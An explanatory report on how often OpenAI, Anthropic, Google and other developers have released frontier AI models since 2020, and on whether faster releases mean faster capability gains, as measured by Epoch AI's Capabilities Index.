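# How often frontier AI models are released, and how fast post-training can be repeated

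## What is a model release, and what work comes before it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it comes out. A few companies make them, including OpenAI (whose models run ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Each sells a family of models and presents one, the flagship, as its most capable. A version is released when people outside the company can start using it, either in a chat application or through an API, the interface that lets other firms' software send requests to the model.

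At the start of the 2020s, a developer could go years between major models. By late 2026 the gap is often only weeks, and many new versions are numbered with a decimal (GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2) when they would once have been given a new whole number. Release dates are easy to look up, but it is much harder to find out what a developer did between two releases, and quite different kinds of work can lead to the same short gap.

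### From random numbers to a public model

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. The weights start out random, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the work of making them useful into two parts, pre-training and post-training. Pre-training comes first and takes longer. A program feeds the model very large amounts of text, has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but it is seldom ready for practical use because it tends to continue a user's text instead of answering it. Post-training is all the training the developer does after pre-training.

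OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe these stages only in outline. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives a much fuller record of a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covering the first training run through the last. The largest has about 375 billion weights. The K2 Team compares it with OpenAI's cheaper models rather than the flagship, so it is a little behind the frontier, but the order of work is still instructive.

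The team pre-trained this model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and that stage used most of the computing power. (Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top bracket on the form.) The team then continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. During this stage, which many developers call mid-training, the team also raised the length of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. Because the task stays the same, mid-training belongs with pre-training, and the resulting model is the base for what follows.

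Throughout training, the team saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. It published 68 of them for the largest model alone. Checkpoints matter for release schedules because a developer can start new work from any of them instead of starting over from random weights.

Post-training draws on three main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference training, people (or other models standing in for them) compare answers, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning, or RL, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use these methods in different orders. Among the open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, OLMo 2 had supervised fine-tuning, then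 preference training, then RL, while Apertus 1.5 had RL before preference training.

The K2 Team began with RL, training five copies of the base model in one domain each: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included knowing when to decline to answer). Merging the five sets of weights into one took a few minutes. Tests showed that the merged model still had weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software through which it acts, so the team finished by training it on worked examples that targeted these weaknesses. The training took 13.3 days of running time, 4.7 for RL and 8.6 for the worked examples. This excludes the gaps between stages, when staff prepared data, ran trials or waited for machines. The calendar time was therefore longer, but the team does not say by how much.

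After training, a model still has to pass tests before it is released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that accompanies their release, covers tests for help with biological weapons, skill at breaking into computers, honesty, and ordinary usefulness. Anthropic took snapshots of the model during training and kept a version without safeguards. Outside evaluators tested different iterations, and their findings informed the decision to launch. The model's knowledge runs to June 2026 and the card is dated 1 September, which leaves two to three months for testing and any training after the newest data. The card does not indicate when training began.

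Models are often released in steps. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and delayed wider access to models of that strength until better safeguards were in place. On 9 July OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT to paying subscribers but not to free users (OpenAI, 2026). Google labels model versions experimental, preview or stable, and a model can stay in preview for months. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, available since 19 February, was still in preview on 1 October. Anyone counting releases has to decide which of these dates to treat as the release date and apply that choice consistently.

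### One base model, several products

Because a base model is a saved file, its developer can post-train it more than once. For example, *Represented but misread* describes three models post-trained from the same base of OLMo 3 7B, a small open model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies RL directly, without first training on worked examples.

Commercial families have more branches. Under the GPT-5 name, OpenAI lists a chat version, the cheaper GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, a Pro version that gives more precise answers, and Codex for programming. OpenAI released the next generation in stages. According to its *Changelog* (2026), the flagship GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, followed by the cheaper Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and GPT-6.1 Terra in October. Around the start of November, approved users got access to GPT-6 Rosalind,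 for biology, and GPT-6 Cyber, for investigating software vulnerabilities. GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol came out on 17 November. A week later, OpenAI added four "healthcare" entries, which are described as existing models paired with software for clinical questions and so apparently have no new weights.

Counting product names can understate or overstate the number of training efforts. The K2 Team pre-trained each of its six model sizes separately, so one family name covers six pre-training runs. Anthropic, on the other hand, states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards, some of which Mythos relaxes for vetted users.

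### What a version number says about the weights

A version number shows the order of models within a tier. GPT-6.2 Sol came after GPT-6.1 Sol and presumably has different weights. A buyer cannot tell from the number whether the developer pre-trained a new base model or post-trained the old one again, how long the work took, or how much better the result is. There is no industry rule for how much retraining a new whole number requires.

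Version numbers are not a reliable count of releases. OpenAI's log from late June to late November 2026 lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra but no GPT-6.1 Astra, and the first Terra model of that generation is numbered 6.1. A developer's flagship, recommended model and newest model can also be different models. According to Wu and colleagues' catalogue, on 1 October Anthropic's default was Claude Opus 5.5, its model for the most demanding reasoning was Fable 5.1, and its newest was the cheaper Sonnet 5.5.

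Technical reports usually don't include how much work separates one version of a model from the next, even for models whose weights anyone can download. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 such releases against 24 requirements for disclosure about pre-training. Only two releases met the requirement on how long development took, and only two met the one on computing power for the final training run. When they compared successive releases in the same family, the later one scored lower in 11 of 24 cases and higher in six. The standard was strict, and some reports gave partial figures.

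A further difficulty is that the model name in an API request can refer to either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed set of weights, while an alias is a pointer that the model's developer can redirect to new weights at any time. *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies* (2023), a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an example from the company's own pages. The alias gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, from 13 June 2023, and was to point to gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 from 11 December. Software that used the alias would get a different model that day without any change to its code, while software that used the snapshot name would keep the old model until OpenAI retired it.

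A model's name does not always show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias that can be pointed at a different model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that mistaking one for the other is common. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the name without a date is an alias for the latest dated snapshot. From the 4.6 generation on, Anthropic dropped the date, and the name is itself a snapshot with fixed weights. Google offers an alias, gemini-flash-latest, and promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind it. A name with a version number can also be moved to a different model. Wu and colleagues record that Xiaomi replaced the model behind mimo-v2.6-pro three days after launch to curb repetitive output. Behaviour can change even when the weights are fixed, since Anthropic may alter the safety filters and other software around a model.

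### Release interval, cycle time and capability gain

People often confuse three quantities when they discuss how fast AI is moving. The release interval is the number of days between one developer's successive releases, under a stated rule for what counts as a release. Cycle time is how long the developer needs to get from one version to the next, whether or not the public sees either. Capability gain is how much better the new version performs.

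A hypothetical developer shows how much a company's releases can differ from the training work behind them. It finishes a base model on day 0 and post-trains it repeatedly. Each round takes 60 days and starts from the previous version. The developer holds version A back for three months of safety testing. At the end, it also offers version C under a separate name, with looser safeguards, to vetted customers.

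| Version | Work begins | Ready | Released | Release interval | Cycle time | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | day 0 | day 60 | day 150 | – | 60 days | 50 |
| B | day 60 | day 120 | day 160 | 10 days | 60 days | 51 |
| C | day 120 | day 180 | day 200 | 40 days | 60 days | 58 |
| C, looser safeguards | – | day 180 | day 207 | 7 days | no new training | 58 |

The developer's pace of work never changed, but someone who saw only the gaps of 10, 40 and 7 days between releases might conclude that it had sped up, slowed down and sped up again. The release after the longest gap brought the big improvement, and the one after the shortest gap brought none. Release dates can also hide a real change in pace, as they would if the developer cut its cycle to 30 days but still released twice a year to suit its customers. When teams work in parallel, the gap between releases can also be shorter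 than the time spent on each version. Three teams that each spend 90 days on a version, and start 30 days apart, can together release a version every month.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, on 29 September. The log doesn't show how OpenAI trained either model, but the K2 Team needed nearly two weeks for post-training alone, probably with far fewer machines. It seems much more likely that work on the two OpenAI models overlapped than that the company trained and tested the second in a week.

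So the intervals between releases may have shortened in recent years because developers have become quicker at getting from one model to the next, or mainly because they release more of what they make. If the development cycle has shortened, the cause could be AI systems that help to build their successors, competition for customers and investors, or more computing power and a training method that a developer can run again from a saved checkpoint.

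## How much shorter have the gaps between releases become since 2020?

OpenAI gave its first outside users access to GPT-3 on 11 June 2020 and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 1,006 days (33 months) later. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) gives the gap as 29 months, which doesn't match these dates. That is almost exactly the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Segreto may have confused the two gaps. The gap is 16 months if GPT-3's release is dated to November 2021, when OpenAI removed its waiting list.

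In 2026, OpenAI released a new flagship every seven to twelve weeks. Published counts all show much shorter gaps between releases than in 2023, but they differ on how much shorter the gaps are and which companies have sped up.

### Flagships from 2020 to 2026

The table below lists the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the release interval in days in brackets. It includes a model if it had a new name or number, its developer presented it as its most capable at the time, and it eventually became available beyond a vetted group. The release date is the first day any outside customer could use the model. The table therefore excludes cheaper models such as GPT-6 Sol, specialised ones such as GPT-5.3-Codex, and the restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

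| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3, 11 June | – | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4, 14 March (1,006); GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November (237) | Claude 1, 14 March; Claude 2, 11 July (119); Claude 2.1, 21 November (133) | PaLM 2, 10 May |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, 13 May (189); o1 (preview), 12 September (122) | Claude 3 Opus, 4 March (104); Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June (108) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 8 February (274); Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 February (7) |
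| 2025 | o3, 16 April (216); GPT-5, 7 August (113); GPT-5.1, 12 November (97); GPT-5.2, 11 December (29) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February (249); Opus 4, 22 May (87); Opus 4.1, 5 August (75); Sonnet 4.5, 29 September (55); Opus 4.5, 24 November (56) | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 February (356); Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March (48); Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November (238) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4, 5 March (84); GPT-5.5, 23 April (49); GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July (77); GPT-6 Astra, 3 September (56); GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November (75) | Opus 4.6, 5 February (73); Opus 4.7, 16 April (70); Opus 4.8, 28 May (42); Fable 5, 9 June (12); Fable 5.1, 1 September (84); Fable 5.2, 9 November (69) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February (93); Gemini 4, autumn (at least 219) |

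The Claude dates from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, and the last Claude date comes from its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 but have no launch entry for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, so even a developer's own log can be incomplete. The GPT-5.1 date comes from iClarified's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1 With Smarter Reasoning and New Customization Features* (2025), and the GPT-5.5 date comes from *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The 新智元 article, dated 26 September, still describes Gemini 4 as a future release. By November, Anthropic was comparing its new model with one called Gemini 4 Carbon (*Claude Fable 5.2*).

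OpenAI's average interval between releases fell from 156 days in 2024 to 114 in 2025 and 68 in 2026. Anthropic's was 126 days in 2023, about 105 in both 2024 and 2025, and 58 in 2026. Google's intervals vary so much (7 days, then 356) that an average means little, and they show no clear trend.

Each yearly average is based on two to six gaps, so one decision about what to count can change it a lot. For example, the table leaves out the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, because its name didn't change. Adding it would split the 249-day gap before Claude 3.7 Sonnet into gaps of 124 and 125 days, and lower Anthropic's 2025 average from 104 days to 80.

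Some gaps also include time a model spent waiting for release. The US administration asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI then slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The 77 and 56 days before those two releases are therefore poor measures of how long OpenAI needed to make the models.

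### Counting only whole numbers

OpenAI has also become considerably faster by a much stricter rule, which counts only new whole-number versions. It took 1,006 days to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 877 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 392 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

Judged only by its whole-number releases, Anthropic appears to have slowed down since 2023. Claude 2 came 119 days after the first Claude. Claude 3 took another 237 days, Claude 4 another 444, and Fable 5, which Anthropic presents as the start of its fifth generation, another 383. The early gaps probably overstate its starting pace, because Anthropic was then a young company releasing its first products.

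Google took 363 days to go from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 2.0 Pro, 286 more to reach Gemini 3 Pro, and at least another 312 to reach Gemini 4. All three companies therefore now take roughly ten months to a little over a year to move up a whole version number. These gaps may reflect marketing schedules as much as training schedules.

### What other people have counted

Segreto counted 67 releases of flagship text and reasoning models by seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI) between March 2023 and mid-July 2026, treating models launched by one company on the same day as one release. There were 8 releases in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 so far in 2026. The average gap between one release and the next, by any of the seven, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026.

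He also reports that the gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026 at Anthropic, and from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years at OpenAI. His latest figures are about half those in the table above, so he evidently counts some models as flagships that the stricter definition excludes.

The trend can also depend on whether intervals are summarized by their mean or their median. In the flagship table, Anthropic's mean interval barely changed between 2024 and 2025, from 106 days to 104, while its median fell from 106 to 75. The 249-day wait for Claude 3.7 Sonnet raises the 2025 mean, but the length of the longest gap doesn't affect the median. OpenAI's median fell from 155.5 days in 2024 to 105 in 2025 and 75 in 2026.

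Broader lists of models give much shorter gaps. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report based on a tracker of ten developers, lists 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. It lists another 55 in 2026 by the end of July, a pace of about 94 a year. By these counts, annual releases grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.5-fold in 2025, but are on course to grow by only about 12% in 2026. According to the report, its automated extraction may contain errors.

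Keenable also made a very narrow count, limited to the 27 models that took first place outright on one benchmark index. The average of the last five gaps between these models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 days by July 2026. That rise and the slower growth in the tracker's totals suggest that most of the acceleration had happened by the end of 2025. The investor Tunguz (2026) likewise describes a sustained pace since November 2025 of about 20 models a month from major developers.

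At the other extreme, LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* includes product variants such as GPT-6.1 Terra Pro. It lists 32 releases from OpenAI, 18 from Google and 16 from Anthropic over 180 days up to autumn 2026. OpenAI released two or three flagships in a period of that length.

The next table shows the number of days between releases for the main series. The 2026 figures cover different parts of the year.

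| Count | What it includes | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto, mean | flagships of seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Keenable, mean | language models of ten developers | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Segreto, mean | OpenAI only | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Flagship table above, mean | OpenAI only | – | 156 | 114 | 68 |
| Segreto, mean | Anthropic only | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
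| Flagship table above, mean | Anthropic only | 126 | 106 | 104 | 58 |

### Which companies have sped up?

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, claimed that releases were accelerating at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else, and he took this as a possible sign that AI was helping to improve AI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked the claim about acceleration by counting major models from five developers since the start of 2023. It found 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, 8 from Google, 7 from Meta and 5 from DeepSeek. Over the latest four quarters, Anthropic released six, about three times its earlier rate, and OpenAI released five, more than double its earlier rate. Google released four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. SwiftAlerts concluded that two of the five developers were accelerating.

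SwiftAlerts is wrong to count zero Meta releases after Llama 4 in April 2025, because Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. Segreto made the same mistake in July, when he said Meta had gone fifteen months without a frontier language model. That same month Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, scored Muse Spark 1.1 at 51 on its index of model intelligence, making Meta one of only six developers with a model above 50. Adding Muse Spark would raise Meta's count from zero to one, which is too little to show acceleration but does show that Meta had not stopped releasing frontier models.

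The sources disagree about Google. SwiftAlerts found that Google's release rate was nearly flat through 2025, then jumped in the second quarter of 2026, which it interpreted as Google catching up. Segreto found that Google's average gap between releases widened in 2026. Both could be right if they counted different models, since Google sells many cheaper Flash models alongside its flagships.

SwiftAlerts also applies its rule against "point releases" inconsistently. The rule is meant to stop a company from raising its count by adding decimals, but the list includes GPT-5.5 and runs up to Claude Opus 4.8. If the list excluded all decimal versions, Anthropic would have five generations, and the gaps between them would not get shorter.

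### How adding developers shortens the pooled interval

Several of the shortest figures are pooled intervals, which measure the time between releases by any developer in a group. They can fall without any company working faster. If five developers each release a model every 60 days, the pooled interval averages 60 ÷ 5 = 12 days. If five more developers join and work at the same pace, it falls to 60 ÷ 10 = 6 days, even though each developer still takes 60 days.

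When developers release at different speeds, their rates add up. A company with an average interval of T days releases 1/T models a day, so the pooled average is

1 ÷ (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + … + 1/Tₙ).

Real releases are irregular, but the formula still holds for long-run averages if launches on the same day count separately.

The figures in 新智元 show how strong this effect can be. From 1 January to 22 September 2026, Anthropic released eight models that the outlet counts as flagships and OpenAI released six, for a pooled interval of 19 days. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 over the same 265 days, or one every nine and a half days. Their pooled interval is shorter because it covers more companies. The average Chinese developer released a flagship about every 95 days, compared with every 33 days at Anthropic and 44 at OpenAI. Pooling all twelve companies gives an interval of just over six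 days.

In one particularly busy week of July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) both released updated models. Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3 on 16 July. Artificial Analysis notes that one or two developers at a time had led its index for most of the period since late 2022, but by mid-July four others were less than ten points behind the leader. With more companies near the frontier, more releases count as frontier releases.

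Segreto acknowledges this and attributes the fall in his pooled figures largely to new entrants. This seems slightly overstated, given his figures for individual companies. In 2024 the interval between releases was 103 days at OpenAI and 116 at Anthropic, so together they released a model about every 55 days. By 2026 the intervals were 35 and 29 days, and together they released one about every 16 days. Over the same period, the rate for all seven companies rose from one every 29 days to one every 8. By the formula above, OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly half of that increase. The other five companies, some of which had barely begun to release frontier models in 2023, account for the rest.

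Forecasts of daily releases also pool developers, so they don't require any one company to release a model every day. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted in September 2026 that there would be a new model every day by early 2027, and Segreto's simplest extrapolation reaches that rate in 2029. Thirty developers that each release one model a month would be enough. Segreto's projections for daily releases by a single company are about 2031 for Anthropic and 2033 for OpenAI, and he doubts even those. Part of the recent fall in the gaps between releases came from developers switching from rare, large releases to frequent, small ones, which they can do only once.

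### Did releases speed up during 2026?

The same effect can occur within one company. Anthropic released Opus models on 5 February, 16 April, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September 2026. The gaps were 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, so they have lengthened since May. In June Anthropic added the Fable line above Opus, and Fable releases have been 84 and 69 days apart. Neither line has averaged more than one release about every two months, but together they averaged one every 38 days from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November.

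This helps to explain a finding by Sullivan (2026) in the business magazine *Fast Company*. He counted eight flagships from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in 2026 up to 22 September. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second, while OpenAI's rose from 46 to 51. For both companies, the time between wholly new flagships hardly changed. He points out that many of the additional releases were cheaper or repackaged versions of an existing flagship.

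Sullivan doesn't list the models he counted, but the release dates give a good idea of which ones they were. OpenAI's figure of 51 days is the average of the gaps before GPT-5.6 (77 days), GPT-6 Astra (56) and the joint release of the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna (19). Leaving out Sol and Luna and adding GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, makes OpenAI's average 69 days for the second half, compared with 67 for the first. The 26-day figure is the average gap in the sequence Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which also mixes the top model with cheaper ones.

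Counting only flagships reverses the result for Anthropic. Its gaps averaged 49 days in the first half of the year and 77 in the second, so it slowed down. But this result depends on the release date used for Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June, suspended three days later and restored on 1 July. If 1 July is the release date, the averages are 62 and 55 days, and Anthropic sped up. With so few releases in six months, comparing the halves of one year can't show whether a company is accelerating.

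### Findings that hold under every rule

OpenAI releases models more often than it did in 2023 and 2024, however releases are counted. In both Segreto's count and the flagship table, the gap between its releases in 2026 is between a third and a half of what it was in 2024. Its latest whole-number generation also arrived in less than half the time of the one before. Anthropic has sped up too, but only if versions with decimals are counted. For Google, Meta and DeepSeek, the counts don't consistently show a similar speedup.

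The pooled interval between releases is shorter in 2026 than in 2023 in both Segreto's and Keenable's figures, though part of the decrease is due to new entrants. The interval halved in some years on some lists, but the popular idea that it halves every year isn't true in general. The counts also differ on whether releases were still accelerating during 2026.

The best-supported change is that developers now release more flagships within one generation. OpenAI released four in the 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and five in the 392 days between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released two in the 444 days between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4, and six in the 383 days between Opus 4 and Fable 5.

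## Does a faster release schedule mean faster progress?

If a developer doubles its number of releases but each one improves half as much, its models get better at the same rate as before. The relationship is a simple identity:

progress per year = gain per release × releases per year.

For example, a gain of 3 points every 60 days and a gain of 6 points every 120 days both come to about 18 points a year.

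GPT-5, for example, followed GPT-4 sooner than GPT-4 had followed GPT-3, but it was a smaller improvement, so by one measure the pace of progress was about the same. That measure is the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's and came 1,006 days later, while GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's and came 877 days later. In both cases the horizon doubled about every 190 days on average.

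Flagship models now come out every couple of months, so measuring the gain from one to the next requires a much finer scale. The best-documented scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How the index works

The ECI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one score per model. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because it no longer distinguishes between models once they all score close to 100%.

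Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each benchmark. In its basic form, a model with ability C has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − d))),

where d is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the ability at which a model gets half the marks, and a is how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch estimates the abilities of all the models and the difficulty and slope of all the benchmarks together. Two models can therefore have comparable scores without having taken all the same tests, though each needs results on at least four.

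The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The formula also helps explain why scores at the frontier are uncertain. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 150 scores 50% on it and a model at 155 scores 73%, but models at 170 and 175 score 98% and 99%, which are hard to tell apart. The strongest models are near the ceiling on many tests, so their ECI scores depend heavily on the few hard ones that remain.

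In December 2025, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The width of that range, almost seven points, equals about half a year of progress at the recent rate.

Scores also change after a model's release, because Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models or tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more benchmarks for the index in July. GPT-5.2's score was 152.0 in December 2025, 153.8 in July 2026 and 153.3 in September. Like any measure built on benchmarks, the ECI can overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it with those benchmarks in mind.

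### The gain from each release

The table below applies the identity to four OpenAI models, using the scores Epoch AI published in July 2026 and those it published in September. The last column gives a rough range for the September rates.

| Step | Interval | Gain (July) | Points a year (July) | Gain (September) | Points a year (September) | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 126 days | 3.8 | 11 | 3.3 | 10 | 5 to 15 |
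| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 84 days | 2.5 | 11 | 3.2 | 14 | 3 to 25 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 49 days | 2.4 | 18 | 2.2 | 16 | −6 to 41 |

The July scores show OpenAI's progress staying level and then jumping by about two thirds, while the September scores show it rising steadily. Only Epoch's estimates changed between the two sets of scores.

Neither pattern means much, because the steps are small compared with the uncertainty. In July the range for GPT-5.2 ran from 151.2 to 160.3, so its upper end was above the central estimate for GPT-5.5, two flagships later. The September ranges are narrower, but each model's range still overlaps the next model's. The rough ranges in the table combine these September ranges and treat the errors in any two scores as independent. Some errors probably affect both models and cancel out, which would make the true ranges narrower. Even so, any rate between 5 and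 15 points a year would fit all three steps.

Frequent releases make this problem worse. A one-point error in the gain changes the yearly rate by about 3 points when the interval is 126 days, and by more than 7 when it is 49. The table leaves out GPT-5.1, which scored 149.8 in July, slightly below GPT-5. If it were included, OpenAI would appear to make no progress for three months and then improve at about 50 points a year for four weeks.

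Measuring over a longer period makes more sense. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI gained 8.6 points in 259 days, or about 12 points a year.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a page listing that researcher's publications, gives it a score of 166 as of 16 September, against 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a gain of 4 points in 56 days, or 26 a year. Both scores should come from the same edition, because using Sol's score of 161.1 from Epoch's data at the start of September would raise the rate to 32 a year. Over the 392 days from GPT-5 to Astra, the gain was 16 points, or about 15 a year.

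### Progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI has tested three times whether progress on the index has accelerated. For its first study, from December 2025, it extended the index back to December 2021, covering 149 models. It kept only the 17 models that had the highest score when they came out, and compared a straight line through those scores with a line that bends once.

The line fitted best with a bend at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast. Even after a penalty for its extra complexity, the bent line fitted better than a straight one, and it also did so in 80 to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the penalty. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

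The 8 April date is very uncertain, with a 90% range from March 2023 to August 2024. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Epoch links both accelerations to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. The first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. One likely reason is that Epoch required the two trend lines to meet. Such a fit can't show a sudden jump in scores, so the line has to bend before the jump.

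Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement and used a stricter test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date. Epoch repeated this for four measures:

- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
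- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools

On the first three, the best predictor was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the study is stronger evidence for an acceleration than for any exact rate.

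WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on working under limits as tight as this benchmark's. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The three measures that did accelerate depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. Results can differ even between programming and mathematics. On Epoch's separate scales for the two fields, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

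### Did more frequent releases cause the speed-up?

More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. If a developer's best internal model improves by 14 points a year and the developer releases it once a year, the public model is on average six months out of date, or 7 points behind. With a release every 60 days, the public model is on average only about 1 point behind. As the developer moves from yearly to 60-day releases, the public model gains about 6 extra points, even though the internal model improves no faster. The extra gains end when the interval between releases stops shrinking.

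Epoch's April 2026 study corrected for the problem by drawing a sloping line between consecutive record scores, instead of holding the score flat until the next release. The correction did not change the study's main conclusions.

OpenAI's record also suggests that the release schedule wasn't the cause. The next table lists its flagships from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, split at the first reasoning model and at GPT-5. The scores come from Epoch AI's September data, except Astra's, which Epoch published two weeks later.

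| Period | Average interval | Average gain per release | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1-preview (March 2023 to September 2024) | 183 days | 3.2 | 6 |
| o1-preview to GPT-5 (September 2024 to August 2025) | 165 days | 7.1 | 16 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (August 2025 to September 2026) | 65 days | 2.7 | 15 |

OpenAI's rate of progress more than doubled between the first period and the second, while the average interval between releases barely changed. Allowing for errors in the scores, the rate was between 3 and 11 points a year in the first period and between 12 and 20 in the second, so the increase is probably real. OpenAI then began to release two and a half times as often, but its rate of progress stayed about the same because each release brought a smaller gain.

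### Is 2026 different?

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated its trend with data up to the start of that month. The top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A straight line fits the newer period well.

Extending that line gives a score of 165.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, which came out that day and wasn't in the data, scored 166. The four models that took the lead earlier in 2026 were also on trend, within two points of the line, though this is weaker evidence because Epoch used them to draw it.

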